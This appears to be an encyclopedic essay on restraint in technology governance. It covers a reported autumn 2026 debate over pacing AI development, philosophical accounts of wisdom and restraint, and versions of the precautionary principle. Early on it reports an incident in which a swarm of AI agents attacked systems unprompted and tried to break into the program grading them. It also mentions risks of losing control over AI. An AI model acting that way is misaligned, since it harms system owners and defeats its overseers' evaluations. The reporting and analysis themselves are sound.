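# Restraint in Technology Governance and the Cost of Delayed Benefits

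## What restraint and delay mean

In technology governance, restraint means deliberately choosing not to develop or release a technology that one could use, or choosing to delay or limit it. For example, a government may keep a medicine off the market until trials are complete, or a company may hold back a product it has already built. Supporters argue that restraint may prevent harm, while critics argue that waiting harms people who would have benefited sooner. A treatment that arrives five years late cannot help patients who died in the meantime. This argument has a long history in medicines, crops, nuclear power and chemicals, and in the autumn of 2026 it divided the companies and governments that set the pace of artificial intelligence (AI).

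### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked his own industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet.

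Amodei thought that slowing AI development could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if developers gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Training and technical progress would continue, but at a pace that left room for safety work. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports his condition that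 no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

The same essay opens with the harm delay can do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who accepts both halves of the essay has to accept that a year's slowdown may lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it. He still holds that such a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. His argument implies that the value of a delay depends on what people do with the time.

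Dario Amodei's competitors quickly supported his call for a slower AI race. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, and Elon Musk of SpaceX also backed the call. Altman soon added that pacing does not mean stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*.

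Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join calls for a coordinated approach. In a post covered by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) gives his reasoning that users will not want agents that depart from their instructions, and that companies face liability for the harm their systems cause. So Zuckerberg objected to coordination, not to restraint itself. His argument works for harms that customers notice or that courts can put a price on, but it is weaker for a harm so large that the company responsible could never pay for it.

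President Trump went further in his refusal, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and that whoever wins AI wins. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, also reports the view of Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks that Altman and Amodei could control the pace themselves without a regulatory framework. Vice President Vance was milder and granted that the technology carries risks, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. Trump's chief reason for not slowing down was China's progress, but China's foreign ministry also criticised the calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained commercial race invites the worst outcomes but questioned whether the industry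 should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Supporters of pacing then had to say what it required. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals discussed in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get all the leading developers to agree. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could monitor and understand AI behaviour to a specified standard. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he named no starting limit or date, and predicted a clash between Trump and the Democrats, who had just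 won the midterm elections.

Two documents followed on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) becomes relative to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next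 model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Critics who wanted more restraint answered within days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for an international agreement. He would resume only if China proved determined to race, and then slowly.

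In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's sentence combines the claim that a pause is infeasible with the claim that it is undesirable. A pause is infeasible if somebody would break it, and undesirable if it would be a mistake even with everyone keeping to it. Showing that it is undesirable requires arguing from the benefits lost or from confidence that developers can build the technology safely now.

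### Forms of restraint

"Pause", "pacing" and "slowdown" covered very different proposals in these exchanges. Five forms of restraint are worth keeping apart.

Permanent renunciation is a decision never to build or use a technology. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 renounced a whole class of weapon in this way. Few people in the AI dispute ask for this. Lifland wants nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to do it safely, a condition that could later be met. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a conditional renunciation by OpenAI, which would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

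A moratorium is a temporary halt, imposed or agreed, on developing or using a technology. It may end on a date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, or on a condition, like Pachocki's monitoring milestone. A halt with a fixed date can run out before anyone has learned anything. If the halt instead depends on a condition that nobody can meet, it becomes a permanent renunciation even though nobody chose one.

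Under licensing, a developer needs permission from an authority, which decides case by case. Medicines reach the market this way, and Amodei's second essay proposes giving government a comparable power to block both commercial releases and training inside the company. Staged release widens access gradually, with each step depending on the results of the last. For example, a few volunteers take a new drug before thousands do. In the last form, a developer pauses voluntarily, as Meta did when it delayed Muse, and its rivals don't have to do the same. Real policies combine these forms, and a licence often includes staged release.

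A limit may also apply to research (finding out how something works or could work), development (building it) or deployment (putting it to use). These stages are separate for a medicine, which moves from the laboratory to clinical trials to the pharmacy, but they overlap in AI. A company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so a rule about public release would not affect the process that worries Amodei most. His waiting period is meant to cover that internal use. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did their damage while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

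A limit on deployment withholds an existing benefit whose size people can estimate, while a limit on research withholds discoveries that nobody can yet describe and can also stop the study of the danger. Amodei regards current models as a rich source of insight into what goes wrong with AI, and a research ban broad enough to cover that work would defeat his purpose in slowing down.

### Two ways of being wrong

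A decision about restraint can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is restraining a technology that would have been safe enough, and a missed hazard is allowing one that turns out to do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator can approve a new heart medicine today or hold it back for a two-year trial that will show whether it has a hidden side effect. If it doesn't, it will save 1,000 lives a year once approved. If it does, approving it today will kill 6,000 more people than it saves before doctors trace the deaths to it.

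| | The medicine is safe enough | The medicine does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve today** | Correct approval: 2,000 people live who would have died during the trial | Missed hazard: 6,000 people die of the side effect before doctors trace it |
| **Hold back for two years** | False alarm: 2,000 people die whom the medicine would have saved | Correct restraint: the trial exposes the side effect and the 6,000 live |

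The labels describe outcomes, not blame. A regulator who had good reasons to require the trial has still raised a false alarm if the medicine proves safe. The harm to the 6,000 is easier to trace, because their medical records list the drug and they eventually hire lawyers. The 2,000 die of heart disease, as other heart patients do, and their families may never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval.

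Given the same evidence, a stricter regulator approves fewer harmful medicines but delays or rejects more beneficial ones. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, and trials are run to provide it. Medicine is an easy case because the trial ends and people learn whether the medicine is beneficial or harmful. A society that permanently gives up a technology may never learn this about it.

The table also treats the columns as fixed facts about the medicine. Amodei disputes this for AI in his second essay. He says building AI is not like throwing dice with a set chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build the system. If he is right, engineers can use a delay to move a technology from the right-hand column to the left, as well as to learn which column it belongs in.

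### Weighing the errors

A risk, in the strict sense, is a possible harm whose probability someone can estimate on good grounds, as an insurer does from accident records. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give well-founded probabilities. Much of the AI debate is closer to deep uncertainty. The Indian Express reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. It also reported that a month earlier the company had raised its rating of the risk of its own models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". The two judgements concern different events, and neither can be checked against a record of past cases.

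Where probabilities exist, the usual tool is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the chance that the heart medicine is harmful. Holding it back saves 6,000 lives with probability *p* and loses 2,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so restraint has the higher expected value when

6,000*p* > 2,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.25.

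If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the regulator should approve, even though the worst case is three times as bad as the loss from waiting. At 40 per cent, the trial is worth the delay. Under deep uncertainty, the regulator has no value of *p* to put into the formula, and much of the disagreement over precaution (restraint or protection adopted before anyone has proved the harm) is about what to do then.

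Irreversible harm is harm that no later decision can undo. A regulator can withdraw a bad medicine but cannot bring back the people it killed. Deaths among patients waiting for a useful medicine to finish its trial are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not favour restraint. The case for restraint is stronger when the harm would also take away people's ability to correct the mistake, as human extinction or a lasting loss of control over AI would.

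Delay cost is the benefit lost because a technology arrives later than it otherwise would. It depends on how much later the technology arrives, which can be far less than the length of the halt that caused the delay. In a model of AI progress by Lifland's group, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. In the same model, if Anthropic kept to a 14-day waiting period throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates have wide error ranges. If they are roughly right, a halt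 that sounds long may sacrifice little benefit and, for the same reason, add little time for safety work.

The question is under what conditions restraint is justified once the losses from delay are counted in full. A full count includes the people who die or go without while they wait, even though nobody can name them. It excludes benefits that would have reached them anyway by another route, and benefits that a disaster would have destroyed. The conditions must be ones that someone could check in a particular case, and they must apply to a heart medicine as well as to superintelligence.

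## Whether wisdom includes restraint

People who want a technology held back often appeal to wisdom. Two who do so in the AI debate are Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, and Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Both say that nearly every definition of wisdom includes restraint, and that people who hold very powerful technology need more wisdom than anyone before them.

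### Where the claim comes from

On Nate Hagens's podcast, Schmachtenberger argued that wisdom includes restraint. Metacast's *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism* (2023) dates the episode to 17 May 2023. In organism.earth's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Hagens suggests that AI needs something like a Sabbath. Schmachtenberger replies that law is largely about restraint, meaning things people agree not to do even when they stand to gain, and that no definition of wisdom is "worth anything" without it. He links the point to someone he calls only Samantha, who he says cares a lot about it.

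Two years later, Harris (2025) said in *The Narrow Path*, the text of a TED talk, that there is "no definition of wisdom in any spiritual tradition that does not involve restraint". In March 2026 he returned to Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, where he credited Schmachtenberger with the line but made a stronger claim, that restraint is the central value of wisdom in every spiritual or religious tradition. Dykstra, in *We Need Wisdom, Not Speed*, quotes a much milder version from Schmachtenberger, that "pretty much any" definition "usually" contains restraint. A tradition that lists restraint as just one of many qualities of wisdom would be consistent with the mild version but would be a counterexample to the strongest.

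Schmachtenberger's main example is the Sabbath. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead of those who rest, and soon everyone has to work every day to keep up. A Sabbath that binds everyone removes this pressure, which he thinks explains why the biblical penalties for breaking it were so harsh. It also gives people a day to ask which goals are worth having. Restraint under a shared rule takes much less strength of character than resting while one's rivals keep working.

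The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Wisdom includes restraint.
2. The more power people have, the more wisdom they need to use it well.
3. So a society with powerful technology should hold back.

Harris supports the second step with the example of a young engineer who adjusts a social media feed and thinks he is only giving people stories they want. His change also affects their attention, relationships and sense of who they are. Schmachtenberger's example is AI in genomics, which might cure cancer but also make biological weapons easier to build, and those weapons could kill the cured patients. Both examples show that powerful tools have effects their makers overlook. This is a strong reason to study those effects, but it is a reason to wait only if studying them takes time.

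The third step does not follow from the first two. A surgeon must be able to decline to operate, and a heart surgeon needs that ability more than a doctor who removes warts, but that doesn't mean she should decline the next operation. The argument needs another premise, that this is an occasion on which a wise person would hold back. Neither Harris nor Schmachtenberger draws the conclusion in its bluntest form. Harris said on The Great Simplification that he wants to steer AI rather than stop it. Schmachtenberger warns that people who refuse the tools that will shape the world lose any say in its future.

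### Aristotle, Aquinas and the Daoists

Aristotle's term for practical wisdom is *phronesis*, the ability to work out what to do for the sake of a good life. Restraint belongs to a related virtue, *sophrosyne*, usually translated as temperance. *Why sophrosyne, an ancient Greek virtue, matters more than ever* (Reed, 2026) describes it as sound-mindedness that combines moderation, reflectiveness and self-knowledge. Aristotle says that temperance preserves practical wisdom, because strong pleasures and pains make people lose sight of their aims. This supports the first premise, since someone who cannot resist a temptation will reason badly about it.

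But Aristotle's temperance concerns bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. He also holds that practical wisdom requires the other virtues of character, including courage, and few people would conclude from this that a wise society should always take the bold course. Temperance is also a mean between two faults, so a person can have too much restraint as well as too little. The sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with the rule that one ought to choose what is intermediate.

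In *Book 6*, Aristotle also reports a saying that one should deliberate slowly but act quickly on the conclusion. He adds that good deliberation has the right goal, manner and timing, and that someone who takes a long time to reach a decision that another person reaches quickly has not yet deliberated well. For a new medicine, this would mean a careful trial followed by prompt approval if the results are good, and it would not justify a regulator's delay in deciding on a completed application.

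Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gives restraint a more definite place. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), he counts caution among eight parts of prudence, his term for practical wisdom. The others are memory, understanding, docility (readiness to learn from other people), shrewdness, reason, foresight and circumspection. *Treatise on Prudence*, a commentary, compares these parts to the roof, foundation and walls of a building, which needs all of them. So nobody is fully prudent without caution, and the first premise holds. Harris's strongest version fails, however, because Aquinas calls foresight the principal part. He also values shrewdness, the ability to judge a situation quickly, because events sometimes leave no time for long deliberation.

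In this scheme, caution helps a person pursue good while avoiding the evil that is often mixed with it. In CCEL's *Whether caution should be reckoned a part of prudence?*, Aquinas considers the objection that no prudent person attempts the impossible, and nobody can guard against every evil. He replies that caution deals with evils that happen often enough for reason to grasp. Rare accidents are too numerous to guard against one by one, though a prudent person can prepare so that they do less harm. On this view, caution would justify testing a new drug for liver damage, which doctors know to look for. Aquinas recommends preparation against dangers that nobody has imagined, and people can prepare for a technology's failures while they use it.

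He also treats some inaction as a vice. In the passage published by the Thomistic Institute, negligence is failing to do a good that one ought to do, or doing it badly, through lack of care. A regulator who neglects to review a drug application is negligent even if the drug turns out to be poisonous. The counterpart of negligence is precipitation, acting without taking counsel.

The Daoist classics describe *wu wei*, often translated as non-action but closer to non-forcing. Dykstra explains it as reading a system well enough to know when intervening makes things worse. The *Daodejing* praises a small country whose people own labour-saving tools, boats and carriages but leave them unused, a direct example of the technological restraint Harris favours. Another chapter advises people to deal with trouble before it appears, while it is still small. In the *Zhuangzi*, a cook has carved oxen for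 nineteen years without dulling his knife, because he cuts where the gaps already are and slows down at difficult places, but he still finishes the ox. A government that followed this advice might make small rules early to avoid needing a ban later.

### Psychological models of wisdom

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main psychological models of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. The MORE Model stresses the resources that help people cope with challenges, such as managing uncertainty and reflecting openly on experience. Balance Theory emphasises using knowledge for the common good by balancing one's own interests with those of others, and the short term with the long term. The models converge on sensitivity to context, intellectual humility (awareness of what one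 doesn't know), balancing interests and bringing different perspectives together.

Restraint is not on that list, so Schmachtenberger's claim about every definition is too strong. The list doesn't contradict Harris's claim about spiritual traditions, since it comes from scientific models. Humility and concern for the long term do sometimes lead to restraint, as a defender could point out, but in one of the paper's own examples humility leads a leading cardiologist to seek information and act on it. She realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history, consults him and, after considering whether his expertise fits the case, adopts his view.

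According to Johnson and colleagues, people need wisdom for problems that calculation cannot solve, such as those where the values at stake share no common scale or the outcomes are deeply uncertain. People rely partly on rules of thumb for these problems, but the rules conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost." On this account, much of wisdom consists in choosing the rule that fits the situation. "Hold back" would then be one of these rules, and a person who always followed it would not be using the judgment needed to choose among them.

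### Jonas, Ellul and Vallor

Ancient and medieval writers did not have to consider technologies that could end human life everywhere. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that such technologies required a new ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier moral rules dealt mostly with acts whose effects stayed close to the person acting. Modern technology affects distant places and future generations, who cannot complain. His new imperative was to act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuinely human life on earth.

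Since nobody can reliably predict such distant effects, Jonas added the rule that a bad prognosis should take priority over a good one when the stakes are this high. One reason was that technological development gathers momentum, which leaves people less and less chance to correct a mistake. He also thought that nobody has the right to bet the existence of humanity, however attractive the prize, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Harris argued similarly on The Great Simplification that curing cancer with one AI would not prevent another from escaping human control, but a loss of control could destroy the benefits of the cure.

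Jonas's rule comes much closer to a presumption against new technology than anything in Aristotle or Aquinas. It applies only to threats to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't cover a heart medicine with a possible side effect. Its weakness is that delay can have a bad prognosis too. Suppose a pandemic were likely to kill most people unless a new technology arrived first. Under the rule, people would then have reason to fear both the technology and its absence. The example also counts against Harris, because the benefit would prevent a disaster. Jonas partly allowed for this, since he thought people might stake everything to avert a catastrophe, though never merely to improve a life that was already tolerable. Applying his rule therefore requires asking what will happen if people wait. The same difficulty arises for legal forms of precaution and for maximin, the rule of choosing the option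 whose worst outcome is least bad.

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul proposed an ethic of non-power. He thought modern societies treat whatever is technically possible as something they must do, and that people could regain their freedom only by agreeing not to do everything they were able to do. Non-power differs from powerlessness because it requires having an ability and choosing not to use it, as when a country could build a nuclear weapon but refrains.

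This account clearly explains what it means to be capable of restraint, but it gives little help in deciding when to exercise it. Ellul was criticising the pursuit of power for its own sake, whereas a hospital wants a new antibiotic to treat patients. People who practise non-power are also vulnerable to those who don't. Schmachtenberger accepts this, and says in the organism.earth transcript that people who try to get things right only for their own group will still fail.

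Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, starts *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) from the premise that people can foresee little about future technologies. Rules written for one device may not fit the next, so she wants people to cultivate character traits that will help them whatever arrives. She lists twelve "technomoral" virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom. Because she draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, her list is some evidence that very different traditions value restraint. Self-control and humility cover much of what Harris means by restraint, but the list also includes courage and flexibility, and a person who lacked those would not be wise in Vallor's sense.

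### Two patients

Doctors practise a form of deliberate restraint called watchful waiting, in which they leave a condition untreated, check it regularly, and treat it if it gets worse. Suppose a doctor sees two patients. One is a 75-year-old man with a small, slow-growing prostate tumour. Surgery could leave him incontinent or impotent, and he may well die of something else before the tumour troubles him. The other is a student with a fever, a stiff neck and a spreading rash, which suggest bacterial meningitis, a disease that can kill within a day. The doctor offers the man watchful waiting and gives the student antibiotics at once, before the laboratory has confirmed the diagnosis.

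Both decisions are wise, although the second means acting on incomplete evidence. Supporters of restraint can reply that the doctor only seems hasty. She can act quickly because other doctors have already deliberated slowly about how to respond to suspected meningitis. This reply is good and fits Aristotle's saying, but it defends preparation and careful thought rather than waiting. The student would still die if the doctor treated waiting as the safe choice whenever she was unsure.

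Suppose a colleague asks why the older man should wait, and the doctor answers that a wise doctor would wait. If "wise" only means "making the correct decision", she has said that waiting is correct because it is correct. The version of Schmachtenberger's claim that Dykstra quotes has this flaw. It describes wisdom as giving up an advantage when taking it is "not the right thing to do", which nobody would dispute. Aristotle noticed the same problem in his own advice to choose the intermediate. He calls it true but not at all clear, and says that nobody would know which medicines to take if told only to take what medical science prescribes.

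To avoid circular reasoning, a supporter of the argument has to describe wisdom by habits that people can observe before they know how things turn out. Johnson and colleagues suggest several, including looking for missing information, imagining different ways events could unfold, and monitoring results. A doctor with these habits would advise the older man to wait because his tumour grows slowly, regular checks should reveal any change, later treatment should still work, and surgery could harm him. The same doctor would treat the student before the laboratory results arrive because the illness progresses faster than the laboratory can test for it, and later treatment may fail. These facts justify both decisions, and calling the doctor wise adds no further reason for either.

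The argument also extends an idea about wise people to societies. Temperance helps people resist their appetites, but a company has no appetites. Classical writers saw less of a gap between individuals and societies than modern readers do. An introduction to the *Ethics* published by Project Gutenberg notes that Aristotle draws no sharp line between people as individuals and people as citizens. A summary of Aquinas by the Catholic Treasury Network lists separate kinds of prudence for rulers, citizens, households and armies. But these are still virtues of individuals, and good people can work in an organisation that rewards them for rushing.

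Schmachtenberger doubts that wisdom carries over easily from small groups to large societies. He argues that people care about those they might hurt when the group is small enough for everyone to know each other. Large societies have to rely on rules, and he considers rule-based law different from wisdom. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* quotes him as saying that binding AI's power to wisdom means restructuring institutions and economies. On a smaller scale, a company can set a waiting period between finishing a product and using it, as Anthropic did with its 14-day experiment, or give someone outside the sales department the authority to stop a launch. Outsiders can check whether such arrangements exist without judging a chief executive's character.

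Personal and institutional restraint differ in who bears the consequences. A person who fasts goes hungry herself. The older man bears the risk of watchful waiting, but he has heard the reasons and can choose surgery instead. When a regulator or an AI company holds back a technology, much of the burden falls on people who may never hear of the decision. Releasing a dangerous technology also affects people who did not agree to it, so neither course is purely a matter of self-control. Personal restraint is admirable partly because people bear the burden themselves, so an institution does not deserve the same credit for restraint when the burden falls on others.

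### A capacity or a presumption

The argument from wisdom supports a capacity for restraint, which is the ability to stop when one finds good reason to. This differs from a presumption in favour of restraint, under which people stop unless someone shows that they may proceed. Of the writers above, only Jonas defends a general presumption, and he limits it to threats to humanity as a whole.

Schmachtenberger also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence before learning why it was put there. Anyone who wants to abolish drug trials should heed it, because lawmakers had reasons for requiring them. But the principle applies to all existing arrangements, including the freedom to experiment, so it cannot support a presumption against new technology in particular.

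Book 2 of the *Ethics* contains a better argument for a presumption. Aristotle advises people to notice which way they tend to go wrong and pull themselves in the opposite direction, as carpenters do when they straighten warped wood. Someone who usually overspends should aim to be a little stingy. Schmachtenberger's view of incentives fits this advice. In a June 2024 episode of The Great Simplification, he says that both markets and history books reward people for creating new things, although removing something is very often the best way to solve a problem.

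Harris told The Great Simplification that, according to an analysis by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe. He did not explain how Russell separated the two kinds of spending, and some ordinary engineering makes a system both safer and more useful. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but even a ratio a tenth as large would suggest that spending strongly favours making AI more powerful.

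Aristotle's advice gives different results for different institutions. An AI company that loses customers and investors when it falls behind has a reason to release too early, so it should habitually lean towards delay. A drug regulator may have the opposite bias, because the public is quicker to blame it for approving a harmful drug than for the deaths of patients waiting for approval. If so, it should approve drugs a little sooner than feels comfortable. A general presumption in favour of restraint would correct the company's bias but worsen the regulator's. Schmachtenberger himself warns in the organism.earth transcript that pursuing any single value at the expense of the others can end up looking like evil, and this applies to restraint too.

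A company with good reason to slow down still needs a way to do so. It has to run tests whose results could change its plans, and someone must have the authority to delay a launch that customers and investors expect. These arrangements sacrifice far less than a halt would. They are worth setting up before anyone knows whether a technology is dangerous, because a company that waits for proof may still be unable to stop once it has it.

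## The precautionary principle and the charge that it contradicts itself

Many governments have written the precautionary principle into law, a family of rules that favor restraint in the face of unproven dangers. Under the weak versions, lack of full proof does not excuse inaction, while the strong versions require restraint when proof is lacking. Critics object that the weak versions add nothing to what people already accept, and that the strong ones forbid every course of action, including restraint.

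The precautionary principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when the government was dealing with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Its supporters could point to past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose dangers regulators disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle later spread from the environment to public health and to dangerous technologies in general. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, extends it to AI.

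### Four versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, if an environmental threat is serious or could do permanent damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. It rules out only that reason, so a government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or would not work. Principle 15 also does not specify who has to prove what.

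In January 1998, about thirty scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin to write a more demanding version of the principle. They believed that existing regulation, particularly regulation based on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and the environment. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The people affected must have a part in the decision, which must also consider the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

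The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a version that officials could apply. Before they invoke the principle, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as possible. The principle applies if that evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure then has to pass several tests:

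- It must be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes out of proportion and sometimes the only possible response.
- It must treat comparable situations alike and be consistent with measures already taken in similar fields.
- Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, in both the short and the long term. Protecting health carries more weight in this comparison than economic considerations.
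- The measure stays provisional. Officials must review it as knowledge improves, and somebody must be responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission counts funding research, informing the public and even doing nothing as possible responses. It ties the review to scientific progress rather than a date, and does not let officials use tight budgets to justify excessive delays in getting results. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials may ask a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

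The most demanding version of the principle requires proof of safety before an activity can go ahead. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that when an activity risks significant damage and scientists are uncertain about the damage or its likelihood, the authorities should prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than the one used in criminal courts, where a jury can convict even if some unreasonable doubt remains.

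The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle he examined. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence is needed, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions are met.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio (1992)** | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
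| **Wingspread (1998)** | Any harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, but some causes and effects remain unproved | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| **European Commission (2000)** | Dangerous effects that may breach society's chosen level of protection | Scientists have found reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk | Compare action with inaction, then choose a proportionate measure and review it |
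| **Proof of safety (2002)** | Significant damage to health or the environment | Any scientific uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different versions of it in mind. A critic may attack the version in the bottom row of this table while a defender is thinking of the one in the top row.

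### A tool that reads scans

Suppose a company wants to release an AI tool that looks for early lung cancer in chest scans. In trials, it found tumours that radiologists had missed. In this invented example, the tool would save 300 lives a year in one country's hospitals if it worked as well as in the trials. But it might have a hidden fault, such as overlooking tumours in images from a make of scanner that the trials did not include. It would then cause 100 more deaths a year than it prevented, because doctors would trust it when it cleared a patient.

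Under the Rio version, applied here to health, the regulator cannot refuse to consider safeguards just because nobody has found a fault yet. A missed cancer is serious and often irreversible, so the regulator should look for cost-effective measures now. It could have a radiologist reread every scan that the tool clears, or limit the tool to scanners that the company has tested. The Rio version doesn't forbid the release or specify a particular safeguard.

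The strong version that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, requires regulation whenever there is "a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. The hidden fault is such a risk, so the regulator must restrict the tool, and must ban it if only a ban would remove the risk completely. But a ban also poses a possible risk to health, because doctors will go on missing the tumours that the tool would have found, and 300 people a year may die.

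### Risks on every side

Sunstein's objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) generalises from cases like this one:

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Every course of action carries some such risk. This is true of releasing a technology, banning it, regulating it lightly and leaving everything as it is.
3. So the principle forbids every course of action.
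4. People always have to take some course of action, even if it is doing nothing, so the principle cannot guide them.

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis, not that it is too cautious. Someone who applied it consistently would have to reject caution as well as action, because caution has risks of its own.

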